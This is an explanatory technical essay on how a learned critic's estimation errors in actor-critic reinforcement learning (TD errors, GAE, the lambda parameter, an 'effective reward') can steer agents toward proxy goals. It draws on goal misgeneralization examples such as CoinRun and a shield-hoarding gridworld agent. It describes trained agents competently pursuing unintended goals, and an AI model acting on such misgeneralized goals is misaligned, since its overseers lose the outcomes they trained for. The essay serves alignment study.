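# How a learned critic's errors can shape the goals of actor-critic agents

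## What does a critic do in training, and why might it matter for an agent's goals?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from a numerical score, without examples of correct behaviour. Actor-critic methods, which are widely used in reinforcement learning, have two learned components. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much score is still to come. The training procedure uses the critic's predictions to determine which of the actor's choices to make more likely.

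Critics make errors, as any learned predictor does. Engineers mostly worry about how those errors affect the speed and stability of learning. AI safety researchers have also raised the possibility that if a critic keeps assigning high values to the wrong situations, the actor may learn to seek them out and continue to do so after training ends.

### Reward, return, value and advantage

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the episode. In their training levels, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall.

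The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, here roughly what is on the screen. The policy is the rule that turns a state into probabilities over actions (run right, jump, wait), and in an actor-critic method the actor is the policy. The reward is the number the game returns after each action, which is 10 when the agent succeeds and 0 otherwise.

The return adds up the rewards from a given moment on, and shrinks each later one by a discount factor γ (gamma) per step:

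G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a coin that the agent will touch a hundred steps from now contributes about 3.7 to the present return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy, so a ledge in front of a pit has a high value for an agent that jumps well and a low one for an agent that tends to fall in.

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Suppose jumping from the ledge gives an expected return of 6, walking leads into the pit for a return of 0, and the current policy does each half the time. The value of the ledge is then 3, so the advantage of jumping is +3 and that of walking is −3. An ideal update would make jumping more likely in proportion to that +3, but the agent can only estimate the advantage.

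An agent learning a game could play to the end and credit every action with the return that followed. This gives the right answer on average, but it is very noisy, because a pointless hop near the start gets the same credit as the jump that cleared the pit. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the noise gets worse as tasks get longer, since the effect of one action mixes with the effects of all the others. A critic offers a way around this. Barto (1995) explains in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* that the critic supplies immediate feedback based on predictions of later reward, so an actor that responds only to the next signal still improves its long-run results.

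### One update, step by step

Suppose an agent is standing on the ledge, in state s. The actor's network outputs a probability for each action, and the program uses these probabilities to sample an action, "jump". The agent lands on the far side, in a new state s′, and receives a reward of 0.

Next comes the TD error (short for temporal difference), written δ. It is the reward, plus γ times the critic's estimate for the new state, minus the critic's estimate for the old one. If the critic's network V outputs 5 for the ledge and 6 for the far side, then

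δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = 0 + 0.99 × 6 − 5 = 0.94.

A positive δ means things went better than the critic predicted. If the critic's estimates were correct, δ would average to zero over the policy's own choices.

The training procedure then adjusts the critic's estimate for the ledge toward a target of r + γV(s′), or 5.94. If the critic stored a separate value for each state, a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the estimate from 5 to about 5.09. But a neural network shares its weights across states, so the same adjustment also changes its estimates for similar screens.

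Last, the procedure adjusts the actor:

θ ← θ + α · δ · ∇log π(a|s)

Here θ is the actor's weights, α is a step size and π(a|s) is the probability of the chosen action. The gradient term points in the direction that makes "jump" more likely on that ledge. The weights move in that direction if δ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and the size of δ determines how far they move.

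The game gave no reward on this step, so the jump became more likely only because the critic's estimate rose from one state to the next. Barto calls the whole TD error "effective reinforcement" and the part that comes from the change in prediction "secondary reinforcement."

A critic that starts out ignorant learns useful estimates gradually, working backwards from the reward. Barto shows this for a task with a single reward at the very end, and his reasoning carries over to the coin. Suppose the critic outputs 0 everywhere at first, each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, and we ignore the discount. On the first successful run, every TD error is 0 until the coin, where it is 10, so the estimate for the last state before the coin rises to 5. On the next successful run, the step into that state produces a TD error of 5, one action before the coin, and the TD error at the coin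 drops to 5. Over many runs, TD errors appear earlier and earlier in the level. They shrink to 0 once the predictions are right, which, Barto adds, requires a regular environment and sensory input rich enough to tell situations apart.

The procedure corrects one guess using another. Barto justifies this by pointing out that the target includes real data, the reward just received, so it tends to be a little more accurate than the estimate it replaces. The method converges to correct predictions under fairly general conditions, at least while the policy stays fixed. Barto also describes a prediction as a kind of recollection of what happened in the same or similar situations, which matters later on.

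The critic's estimates appear twice in the TD error. The subtracted term V(s) is a baseline, meaning that it does not depend on which action the agent took. It changes the noise of the actor's update but not its average direction, because the actor's probabilities in a state must sum to one, so shifting the credit of every action there by the same amount favours none of them on average. The term γV(s′) stands in for rewards that the agent has not yet observed, which is called bootstrapping. This term can change the average direction of the update because the agent's action affects which s′ it reaches.

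An error in a bootstrapped estimate can therefore favour one action over another. Suppose a ladder in the level leads to a dead end, which the critic estimates at 8 when its true value is 0. The path to the right leads to a state that the critic correctly estimates at 6. From a fork with an estimate of 5, again ignoring the discount, climbing gives a TD error of +3 and walking right gives +1, so training favours climbing. If the critic had misjudged only the fork, both TD errors would have shifted by the same amount, and training would have correctly favoured walking right.

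According to Schulman and colleagues, the TD error is an unbiased estimate of the advantage if the critic's values are correct, but otherwise it yields biased updates. Bias is error that does not average out with more data. They consider it worse than noise because a biased learner with unlimited data may still end up with a poor policy that is not even a local optimum.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the commonly used algorithm that combines these pieces. According to lecture slides from Stanford, it uses advantage estimates to reduce the noise, takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience, and keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Researchers have used PPO to play the game Dota and to fine-tune language models on human feedback, and Langosco and colleagues used it to train their CoinRun agents. PPO usually relies on observed rewards for some number of steps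 and on the critic after that, and a parameter λ sets the balance between the two.

### Two claims and two rival views

A state is overrated if the critic assigns it a higher value, relative to the alternatives, than its true value under the current policy warrants. The dead end at the top of the ladder is an example. The idea that a critic's errors shape an agent's goals combines two separate claims about overrated states.

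1. **The claim about training.** While the critic overrates a state, the updates reward the actor for reaching it, much as if the game paid a bonus there.
2. **The claim about the trained policy.** After training, the actor keeps pursuing what the critic overrated, including in places where doing so earns nothing.

A critic's errors can reinforce a behavior during training without giving the agent a lasting goal. For example, an agent might get credit for climbing ladders in early levels because the critic overestimates the value of the dead ends they lead to, then lose the habit when that estimate falls and finish training with no preference for ladders. An agent can also learn an unintended goal when the critic's estimates are accurate throughout. It might go to the right-hand wall of every new level because going right always led to a coin in training.

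Langosco and colleagues describe the actor in these methods as learning to optimize the critic's approximate value function. This is true only to the extent that training bootstraps from the critic's estimates, so it doesn't follow from the definition of an actor-critic method. If the critic serves only as a baseline, the actor learns from real returns.

A finished PPO agent acts without its critic, so any influence the critic had must by then be in the actor's weights. But an actor-critic agent that plans generally uses its learned critic, not the reward itself, to judge whether a plan is good, as Steven Byrnes points out in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He gives the example that many people refuse an addictive drug that their brain's reward system would score highly, because their learned sense of value rates taking it as bad. In a planning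 agent, a bad estimate can affect which plan the agent chooses, and the reward can correct the estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan. A more recent post, *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), treats alignment as centrally a matter of getting the critic to value the outcomes people want.

One rival view is that critic error only slows learning, because the rewards the agent collects keep correcting the critic until its mistakes disappear. Another is that the actor's goals form independently of the critic's, because the actor generalizes in its own way from the actions that training strengthened. The second view has some support from CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic had learned different things. It also has some support from Alex Turner's broader argument, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a training signal doesn't become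 an agent's goal just because it shapes the agent's network.

### Proxy goals and goal misgeneralization

A proxy goal is something that was correlated with reward in training and that the agent pursues even when it no longer leads to reward. In CoinRun, getting to the far right of the level is an obvious candidate. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they occur more often than the reward.

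Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training reward specified. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at first. In training, a partner always walks the correct order, and the agent learns to follow. When the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. When they swap in a partner that always walks a wrong order, the agent steers round every obstacle but follows that partner from one penalty to the next, even though it receives its past reward as an input. Its score ends up well below the 0 or 1 that random movement would usually earn.

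Saying that an agent "pursues" a goal assumes nothing about inner wishes. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour look like a good solution to some task, and that the agent be able to do the intended task instead. Langosco and colleagues offer a statistical version, which compares how probable the agent's path is under a mixture of reward-seeking agents and under a mixture of arbitrary, unoptimized policies. In a small gridworld, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and about 0.07 for a policy that just got stuck. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

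The usual remedies for incompetence can backfire when an agent has learned the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) considers a planning agent whose learned model of reward is systematically biased. If engineers improve the agent's model of how the world works, it pursues the wrong goal more competently.

A better reward function would not have helped in CoinRun, because the reward is already correct. The agent gets 10 if and only if it touches the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) uses the coin to make this point. In the training levels, "touch the coin" and "go to the end" always earn the same reward, so the data cannot favour either goal, and what the agent learns depends on which is easier for its network and training algorithm to pick up. The agent's score can help distinguish a misgeneralized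 goal from exploitation of a badly written reward, because an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on a correct reward, while an agent that exploits a bad reward scores well on it.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal and the reward don't coincide perfectly in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes in a gridworld where apples gave a reward of +1, collisions with monsters gave −1, and shields gave no reward but protected the agent. In 200-step test episodes, the agent still gave up apples to gather shields after the monsters were gone. The training rewards had distinguished apples from shields. But monsters were almost always present during those 25 steps, and while they were, having a shield raised the value of a state, which is the quantity a critic learns to predict.

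A critic learns from the same episodes as the actor, so its training data contains the same ambiguity. If every coin is beside a wall, a critic that responds only to the wall predicts the return as well as one that responds to the coin, and TD errors cannot distinguish them. The critic that responds to the wall overestimates the return only when the agent reaches a wall without a coin.

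## When does an error in the critic change what the actor is trained to do?

The critic's error about the dead-end ladder misled the actor because the update used the actual reward for only one step and the critic's estimate for everything after that. If the update had used the actual rewards through the end of the episode, climbing would have earned 0, however high the critic's estimate. PPO falls between these two extremes, and how much of the critic's error reaches the actor depends on λ and on how many steps away the rewards are.

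### How GAE mixes rewards with estimates

PPO usually does the mixing with generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, the method that Schulman and colleagues analysed. It starts from a family of advantage estimates. The k-step estimate adds up k observed rewards and then uses the critic for the rest:

−V(s_t) + r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(k−1) r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k})

With k = 1 this is the ordinary TD error. GAE averages the estimates for every k, giving the k-step one a weight of (1−λ)λ^(k−1). At λ = 0.95 the one-step estimate gets 5% of the weight, the two-step estimate 4.75%, and so on down. The average simplifies to a weighted sum of TD errors:

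Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0, only the first TD error is left. At λ = 1, the critic's estimates after V(s_t) cancel, because each is added at the end of one step and subtracted at the start of the next. This leaves the observed return minus the baseline V(s_t), so even a critic that output random numbers would not bias the average update.

Schulman and colleagues prove a slightly more general form of this. An advantage estimate leaves the average update unbiased if it equals an unbiased estimate of the action's return minus any quantity fixed before the agent acted. GAE with λ = 1 always meets this condition. With λ below 1, it generally does so only if the critic's values are correct.

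The discount γ also introduces a bias when the goal is to maximize the undiscounted score. This bias exists even with a perfect critic, whereas λ introduces bias only when the critic is wrong. *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) similarly separates actor-critic bias into a part from cutting off the horizon and a part from the critic's approximation.

Schulman and colleagues' warning that unlimited data does not remove bias applies to the bias that comes from the critic. They add that the biased algorithm may fail to converge. They still recommend accepting some bias, though they found it too large at λ = 0. Learning to balance a pole was fastest with λ between 0.92 and 0.98, and teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk worked best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99. For getting the robot to stand up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well.

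According to *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), a biased update can speed learning up or slow it down, depending on whether the bias points along the true gradient or against it. If the bias is small compared with the true gradient, each step still improves the policy in expectation. An inaccurate critic therefore misdirects the actor only if its error is large enough and favours the wrong actions.

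### The effective reward

A rearrangement of the GAE formula shows what the actor gets credit for. Written out in full, the sum of TD errors is

Σ (γλ)^l [ r_{t+l} + γV(s_{t+l+1}) − V(s_{t+l}) ], for l = 0, 1, 2, …

Take any state after the first, say s_{t+l+1}. Its estimate appears twice. The TD error for the step into the state contributes +(γλ)^l · γV, and the TD error for the step out of it contributes −(γλ)^(l+1) · V. Together they leave (γλ)^l · γ(1−λ)V. Only the first state's estimate has no partner, so

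Â_t = −V(s_t) + Σ (γλ)^l [ r_{t+l} + γ(1−λ)V(s_{t+l+1}) ]

The first term is a baseline and favours no action. The rest has exactly the form of a return. It is the return the agent would get in a different game, with a steeper discount of γλ and with a reward at each step of

r + γ(1−λ)V(next state).

With a fixed critic, GAE updates the actor as if a small bonus were added to the game's usual reward for every state reached, in proportion to the critic's estimate for that state. The usual reward plus this bonus is called the effective reward.

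With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, the bonus is about 0.05 times the estimate, while the real reward has a weight of 1. But the agent collects the bonus on every step, so it adds up. The discount γλ is about 0.949, which gives the altered game a horizon of about 20 steps. An agent that stayed permanently in a region with an estimate of 6 would collect a bonus of about 0.3 per step, for a discounted total of about 5.9, nearly the whole estimate.

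If the critic is accurate, the bonuses do no harm, because they replace exactly what the steeper discount removes. An action's proper credit for a reward that arrives k steps later is γ^k times the reward's size. A share λ^k of that credit comes from the reward itself, and the remaining 1 − λ^k comes from the critic's estimates along the way. At λ = 0.95, the critic's share is 40% for a reward ten steps away, 92% at fifty steps and over 99% at a hundred. A language model's answer can run to thousands of tokens, so at this setting a reward at the end would have practically no direct influence on the early tokens.

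*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) builds the same altered game on purpose. Its method starts with a heuristic, a rough guess at the value of each state made before training from domain knowledge or old data. It adds γ(1−λ) times the heuristic to the reward and lowers the discount to γλ. The new reward is the effective reward with the heuristic in place of the critic. The shorter horizon is meant to speed up learning. Because the construction is the same, the paper's theorems also describe what a GAE actor would learn if its critic stayed fixed.

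### Two routes

The bonuses can outweigh a real reward. Suppose an agent must choose between two routes of equal length, with γ = 1. Route A ends in a reward of 1, but the critic underrates every state along it at 0.2. Route B ends in no reward, but the critic rates every state along it at 0.9. The agent has no choices after the fork, and the final state of each route has a value of 0.

If the corridor ends on step n, counting the step out of the fork as the first, the agent passes through n−1 intermediate states. The bonuses for them add up to the critic's estimate times 1 − λ^(n−1), and the final reward has a weight of λ^(n−1). For ten steps at λ = 0.95, λ⁹ is about 0.63, so

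Route A: 0.2 × 0.37 + 1 × 0.63 = 0.70
Route B: 0.9 × 0.37 + 0 × 0.63 = 0.33

The actor correctly learns to take route A, though the margin between the scores is smaller than the true 1 to 0. With fifty steps, λ⁴⁹ is about 0.08, and the scores become 0.26 for A and 0.83 for B. The critic's errors are the same as before, but training now favours route B, which leads to no reward.

| λ | A, 10 steps | B, 10 steps | A, 50 steps | B, 50 steps |
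|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

In the ten-step version, the preference switches to route B when λ drops below about 0.906. In the fifty-step version, it switches when λ drops below about 0.982. If λ stays at 0.95 and the corridors get longer, it switches at 19 steps.

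These numbers assume that the critic stays fixed. In a real run, the TD error of −0.9 at the end of route B would also begin to lower the critic's estimates there, and much of the outcome depends on whether that happens before the actor has settled on a route. The example still shows that the size of the critic's error alone doesn't determine the harm, since a setting of λ that is safe when rewards come quickly can be unsafe with the same critic when they come late.

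### Why the bonuses do not cancel out

Reinforcement learning has a well-known result that seems to rule this out. Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, takes any function Φ of the state and changes the reward to

r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Adding the discounted change in a state function Φ to the reward cannot alter which policy is best. The agent loses on leaving a high-Φ state what it gained by entering it, so the additions cancel over an episode, except for the term for the starting state. If Φ is the critic's value estimate, the shaped reward is the TD error. An engineer could therefore use TD errors from a very inaccurate critic as the agent's reward without changing the best policy.

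The gain and the loss cancel only if they have the same discount. GAE discounts the TD errors by γλ instead of γ, as Schulman and colleagues point out when they describe the method as a form of reward shaping. On the ten-step route B, the agent gets credit for the rise to 0.9 when it enters and loses 0.9 at the end. Discounted back to the fork, the loss is only 0.57, which leaves the net gain of 0.33 shown in the table. On the fifty-step route, the loss shrinks to 0.07.

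Schulman and colleagues justify the extra discount by arguing that an accurate critic assigns credit early. If an action leads to a reward fifty steps later and the critic is accurate, the TD error includes the whole benefit as soon as the agent reaches the better state. On average, later TD errors then add no information about the action, only noise from other events, so shrinking them reduces noise without losing information. But if the critic is wrong, the later TD errors correct for its mistake, and shrinking them removes part of that correction.

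*Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) derives the term missing from an actor-critic update that scores each action by the critic's estimate and ignores everything observed afterwards. This term is itself a policy gradient, for an imaginary game in which the reward at each step is the critic's error, meaning the actual reward plus the discounted next estimate minus the current one. It would steer the actor away from states and actions where the critic's estimate is too high by this measure, because the imaginary reward there is negative, and toward those where the estimate is too low. GAE multiplies the error found l steps later by λ^l, so it includes only part of this correction unless λ = 1.

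Wen and colleagues then restored the missing piece by training a second critic to predict the first critic's accumulated errors and adding its output to the actor's update. On a small maze of four rooms, with three runs per method, the corrected agent learned fastest. A standard actor-critic agent reached about the same final score but needed over 150,000 more steps of experience. The correction also made learning more efficient on three simulated control tasks and clearly raised the final score on one of them.

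In these tasks, the bias mostly slowed learning, which fits the view that critic error has no other effect. But the maze was a favourable case because its critic stored a separate value for every state and action, so an error in one place could not spread to another. Wen and colleagues also measured only the score on the training task, which would not have revealed a proxy goal.

### Which errors do harm

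Cheng and colleagues prove theorems that further clarify which errors matter. They compare the policy an agent learns in the altered game with the best possible policy in the real one, and split the shortfall into two parts. One part comes from playing the altered game imperfectly. The other, which they call bias, comes from training on the altered game instead of the real one. As λ falls, the altered game gets a shorter horizon and becomes easier to solve, but the bias can grow. At λ = 1 the bias is zero, whatever the heuristic.

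An error in the critic changes what the actor is trained to do only if it changes the differences between the values of states. If a critic overrates every state by 5, the bonuses for all actions rise by the same amount, so the actor is still trained to prefer the same actions.

Their proof assumes that the game never ends or that the constant also applies after it ends. Implementations of GAE normally set the value of a finished episode to 0, so a uniform error in the other states does have an effect. Suppose the critic in the corridor example overrates every intermediate state by c. At λ = 0.95, a ten-step route gains 0.37c and a fifty-step route gains 0.92c, so the error favours the longer route. In CoinRun, where touching the coin ends the episode, such a critic would make finishing look slightly worse than it is.

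For errors that differ between states, Cheng and colleagues give an upper bound on the bias. It is γ(1−λ) times the sum of two terms:

1. **Underrating on the best path.** Follow the best policy in the real game and add up how far the critic's estimates fall short of the best achievable values, with a discount of γλ.
2. **Overrating on the learned path.** Follow the policy that the agent learned and add up how far the estimates exceed the best values achievable in the altered game, with a discount of γ.

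Errors elsewhere do not affect the bound. For example, a critic can badly overrate a room that the learned policy never visits, or underrate one that the best policy never visits, without increasing the bound.

The corridor example needs both kinds of error, underrating route A and overrating route B. If the critic had rated A correctly at 1 and overrated B at 0.9, A would have scored 1 at every length and B less than 0.9. If it had underrated A at 0.2 and rated B correctly at 0, A would still have scored higher. Overrating alone can divert the actor only if the critic rates B above A's true value of 1. With a rating of 1.5 for B and a correct rating for A, the preference flips at 23 steps.

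The two terms also have different discounts. With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, underrating counts over roughly the next 20 steps and overrating over roughly the next 1,000. This is a reason to prefer cautious estimates, and Cheng and colleagues recommend heuristics that err on the low side. However, this is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that overrating does fifty times the damage.

They also give a test for a heuristic that adds nothing to the overrating term. In every state, at least one action must lead to a reward plus a discounted next estimate that is at least as high as the state's own estimate. Ignoring the discount, route B fails this test only in its last state, which is estimated at 0.9 but leads to 0. Each earlier state at 0.9 leads to another at 0.9. One unsupported estimate at the end of a route is enough to make the whole route attractive, if every estimate before it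 is consistent with the next.

The true value function of any policy, even a poor one, passes the test of Cheng and colleagues. So a critic can overrate a state relative to the current policy without overrating it by their standard. Suppose the critic rates a ledge at what a skilled jumper would earn there, while the current actor usually falls in the pit. The updates then push the actor toward the ledge too early, but it could learn to earn the return that attracts it, whereas nothing it could learn would make route B worth taking.

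A critic that accurately values a poor policy can still mislead the actor if it is never updated. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten cells. A small reward lies to the left of the start, while to the right the agent must take a penalty before it reaches more reward. The best policy always goes right. The researchers tried the true value functions of two policies as heuristics at λ = 0.5. One policy was short-sighted, and the other moved at random and earned even less from the starting cell. Only the random policy's values had the same trend along the row as the best achievable values, and only the agent using them learned to go right.

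Neither heuristic overrated anything in the paper's sense, so the failure came from underrating the path to the better reward. This failure would be less serious in ordinary actor-critic training. A short calculation from the paper's lemmas confirms that if the critic is accurate for some policy, an agent that fully solves the altered game ends up at least as good as that policy. The critic then learns the values of the improved policy, and the actor can improve again. But if the critic overrates a dead end, a single round can make the policy worse.

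### How much the theorem can predict

From the same analysis Cheng and colleagues derive a worst-case figure. If the critic is within ε of the best achievable values in every state, allowing for a constant shift, the bias is at most

ε(1−λγ)² / (1−γ)².

With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, the bound is about 2,600ε. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 1,000, and with a critic error of 0.4 the bound allows a shortfall larger than the whole range of possible returns. The bound is also looser than necessary. An intermediate line of their proof simplifies to 2γ(1−λ)/(1−γ) times ε, or about 100ε. That version correctly falls to zero at λ = 1, where the published one still allows a bias of ε.

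Even the figure of 100 applies only if the critic is wrong by the full ε, in the harmful direction, at every step of both paths, so it predicts little about an actual training run. In practice, their method did well with imperfect heuristics. For simulated robots, they fitted a network to the returns of fifty earlier policies of mixed quality and used its predictions as the heuristic. Agents learned faster with this heuristic than without it, although on one swimming task they may have settled on a worse solution. On a hopping robot, with γ = 0.999, a constant λ of 0.95 worked best, and raising it above 0.98 lowered performance.

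The theory also leaves open how to measure a critic's quality. Schulman and colleagues posed the open question of how error in the values relates to error in the actor's update. Engineers usually train a critic to minimize its average squared error over the states in a batch, but the bound of Cheng and colleagues depends on the sign of the error and where it occurs. A critic can therefore have a low average error that falls entirely in the one corridor that matters. Even a large error can be harmless if the critic is wrong by the same amount everywhere.

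A more basic difference is that the heuristic in these theorems is fixed before training. Cheng and colleagues remove its influence by manually raising λ toward 1 as the agent gains experience. A critic changes with every batch, so the effective reward changes too, and the actor follows a target that depends partly on its own behaviour. *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats actor-critic training as gradient ascent in biased directions, where the number of critic updates between actor updates determines the size of the bias. For critics that are linear in their weights, the average error shrinks as those updates accumulate. The effective reward therefore shows the direction in which the actor is moving now, but not how long it will keep moving that way.

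A changing critic can also cause the opposite problem, by fitting a batch before the actor learns from it. If the fit were perfect, every TD error in the batch would be 0 and the actor would learn nothing from it. Schulman and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by updating the actor with the critic from before the latest batch.

### Critics whose errors cannot reach the actor

There is one family of critics for which inaccuracy does no harm at all, even without observed returns in the actor's update. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved this, and Konda and Tsitsiklis found a very similar result independently. The critic in their theorem scores actions, and it has to be compatible with the actor. Its output f(s,a) must respond to its own weights in the same way that the logarithm of the action's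 probability responds to the actor's weights:

∇_w f(s,a) = ∇_θ log π(a|s)

For an actor that turns a weighted sum of features into probabilities, the critic must then be a weighted sum of the same features, shifted so that its scores average to zero in every state.

Suppose, for example, that an agent meets the ledge equally often by day and by night, but its actor receives no information about the light, so it must jump with the same probability in both. That probability is currently one half. Jumping has an advantage of +3 by day and −1 by night, when the far side is slippery. A compatible critic uses the same features as the actor, so it must also give jumping a single score, and the best fit is +1. This score is off by 2 in each case, but it is exactly right for deciding whether the actor should jump more or less often in both, which is the only change the actor can make.

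The general statement is that the critic's errors average out to zero in every direction in which the actor's weights can move:

Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − f(s,a)] = 0

Here Q(s,a) is the true expected return of action a in state s, and d(s) measures how often the policy visits s. The actor's average update is the same as it would be with the true values.

Sutton and colleagues' result depends on conditions that a critic in a modern PPO agent does not meet. The critic must learn from unbiased estimates of the return, such as complete observed returns, so it cannot bootstrap. It must also learn from the current policy's own experience and reach its best fit before the actor is updated. They also report Tsitsiklis's remark that linear critics may be the only ones that qualify. Wen and colleagues observe that neural-network critics violate the compatibility requirement and that, in practice,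 they are not trained to convergence between updates.

Sutton and colleagues add that their critic, which scores actions directly, only has to get the relative values of the actions right within each state. Adding any function of the state to the scores does not change the average update. An overrated state does cause trouble in GAE, because the critic there scores states and the algorithm compares two actions by comparing the states they lead to. An error that differs between two neighbouring states then becomes an error about which action is better.

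The theorem is still relevant to ordinary critics. An error can affect the actor only through choices the actor can make. If a critic overrates every level with a blue background, but the agent cannot choose its level and the background never changes, then no action can make a blue background more likely. The error could still interact with episode length, but it cannot create a preference for blue over green.

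### Actors that learn only from the critic

At the other extreme, some algorithms give the actor no observed rewards. They are common in robotics, where an action is a set of continuous quantities such as the torques on the joints. The critic takes a state and an action and predicts the return. The training procedure then computes how a small change in the action would change the critic's output, and adjusts the actor's weights to raise that output.

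Suppose the best torque in some position is 2, but the critic's estimate peaks at 3. Each update then moves an actor that chooses 2 toward 3. Later rewards can affect this only by first changing the critic, because the update has no λ that could be raised to give observed returns more weight. Schulman and colleagues gave as a reason to prefer a critic that scores states that a learned score for each action allows only the high-bias form of the update. They also acknowledged that other researchers had made action-scoring methods work with careful tuning, on problems with fewer dimensions than the ones they studied themselves.

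*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) compares an actor update that follows the critic's estimates with a hypothetical one that follows the true values. If the steps are small enough, the policy trained on the critic's estimates has a true value no higher than that of the policy trained on the true values. The paper also shows that the update itself leads to overestimation, because it selects actions for their high estimates. Wen and colleagues place Soft Actor-Critic, a popular algorithm of this type, among the methods that train the actor to maximize an objective defined by the critic.

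In these algorithms, reward affects the actor only through what the critic has learned from it, so it is nearly accurate to say that training pushes the actor toward what the critic overrates and not toward reward. That statement is too strong for GAE, where the effective reward contains the real reward at full weight plus a bonus for the critic's estimate, and training pushes the actor toward both. At λ = 0.95, 77% of the credit for a reward five steps away reaches the actor directly, so the critic would have to be badly wrong to mask it. For a reward fifty steps away, only 8% does, and the critic's estimates largely determine what the actor learns.

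## Why would a critic overrate the wrong states?

To give an agent a proxy goal, a critic has to overrate the same kind of state repeatedly, in many levels and for a long time. Random errors would push the actor in different directions from batch to batch and mostly cancel out over a long training run. Consistent errors can come from gaps in the training data, the way a network shares its weights, and the critic's loss function. Algorithms that select the highest of several noisy estimates add some overestimation, and a language model's critic can inherit errors from the reward model that supplies its starting weights.

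### When the critic is right

A critic can be right to give a high value to something that earns no reward. In Shah and colleagues' gridworld, a shield raised the agent's expected return while monsters were around, so a critic would overrate shields only once the monsters were gone.

The actor would have received credit for picking up shields during training even from a perfect critic or from the observed returns alone. So if the agent later hoards shields in a world without monsters, errors in the critic's training estimates need not be the cause. Blaming critic error for a proxy goal requires identifying states that the critic overrated while the actor was learning from its estimates.

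### Two features that always appear together

Suppose that in every training level the reward is a small key, worth 10, which hangs under a large banner. A very simple critic computes its estimate as a weighted sum of two inputs. The banner covers more of the screen, so its input is 3 when it is in view, while the key's input is 1. The agent always sees them together, just before it collects the reward, so the critic fits the data perfectly if

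3 × w_banner + 1 × w_key = 10.

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. A critic that ignores the banner (weights of 0 and 10) has zero loss, and so does one that ignores the key (weights of 10/3 and 0). The training procedure determines which pair the critic learns. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so if both weights start at 0, the banner's weight grows three times as fast as the key's. Training stops at weights of 3 and 1, where the banner accounts for 9 of the 10 points. This critic would rate a banner without a key at 9 and a key without a banner at 1.

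Deep networks are harder to analyse because they build their own features. The outcome still depends on which feature is simpler or more prominent for the network, as with the coins and walls in CoinRun.

Of the possible critic errors, this one most clearly predicts a stable proxy, because the banner means the same thing in every level and more training on the same levels does not correct its weight. But while the banner and the key stay together, the critic's estimates in training are all correct, so it does not distort the actor's updates. It can mislead the actor only if training includes some states where the banner appears without the key, and in those states the missing reward also starts to correct the critic. For the critic's error to produce a proxy, such states must therefore be common enough to affect the actor but too rare to correct the critic quickly. Without them, the actor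 might still learn to head for banners, but through its own generalization.

Chance can produce a weaker version of the same problem. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with a randomly chosen video playing in the background of each episode. The videos had nothing to do with the task, but over a limited number of episodes, some will happen to coincide with higher rewards than others. This problem is weaker because more episodes would remove the coincidence, whereas they wouldn't help a critic separate a banner from a key that always hangs under it.

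### Details that predict value but not action

Raileanu and Fergus argue that a critic often needs information that is useless for choosing actions. Their example comes from Ninja, a game in Procgen, a benchmark with computer-generated levels. Two levels of Ninja open with the agent, the bombs and the platform in equivalent places, and the correct action in both is to move right. But a standard PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With γ = 0.99, the reward of 10 at the end would be worth about 7.9 at the start of the short level and 6.1 at the start of the long one.

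The agent can see only part of a level, and the only clue to the level's length in the opening scene is the background color, which is black in the short level and blue in the long one. A critic can therefore reduce its loss by associating black with a higher value. The PPO critic in the example gave the short level a higher estimate.

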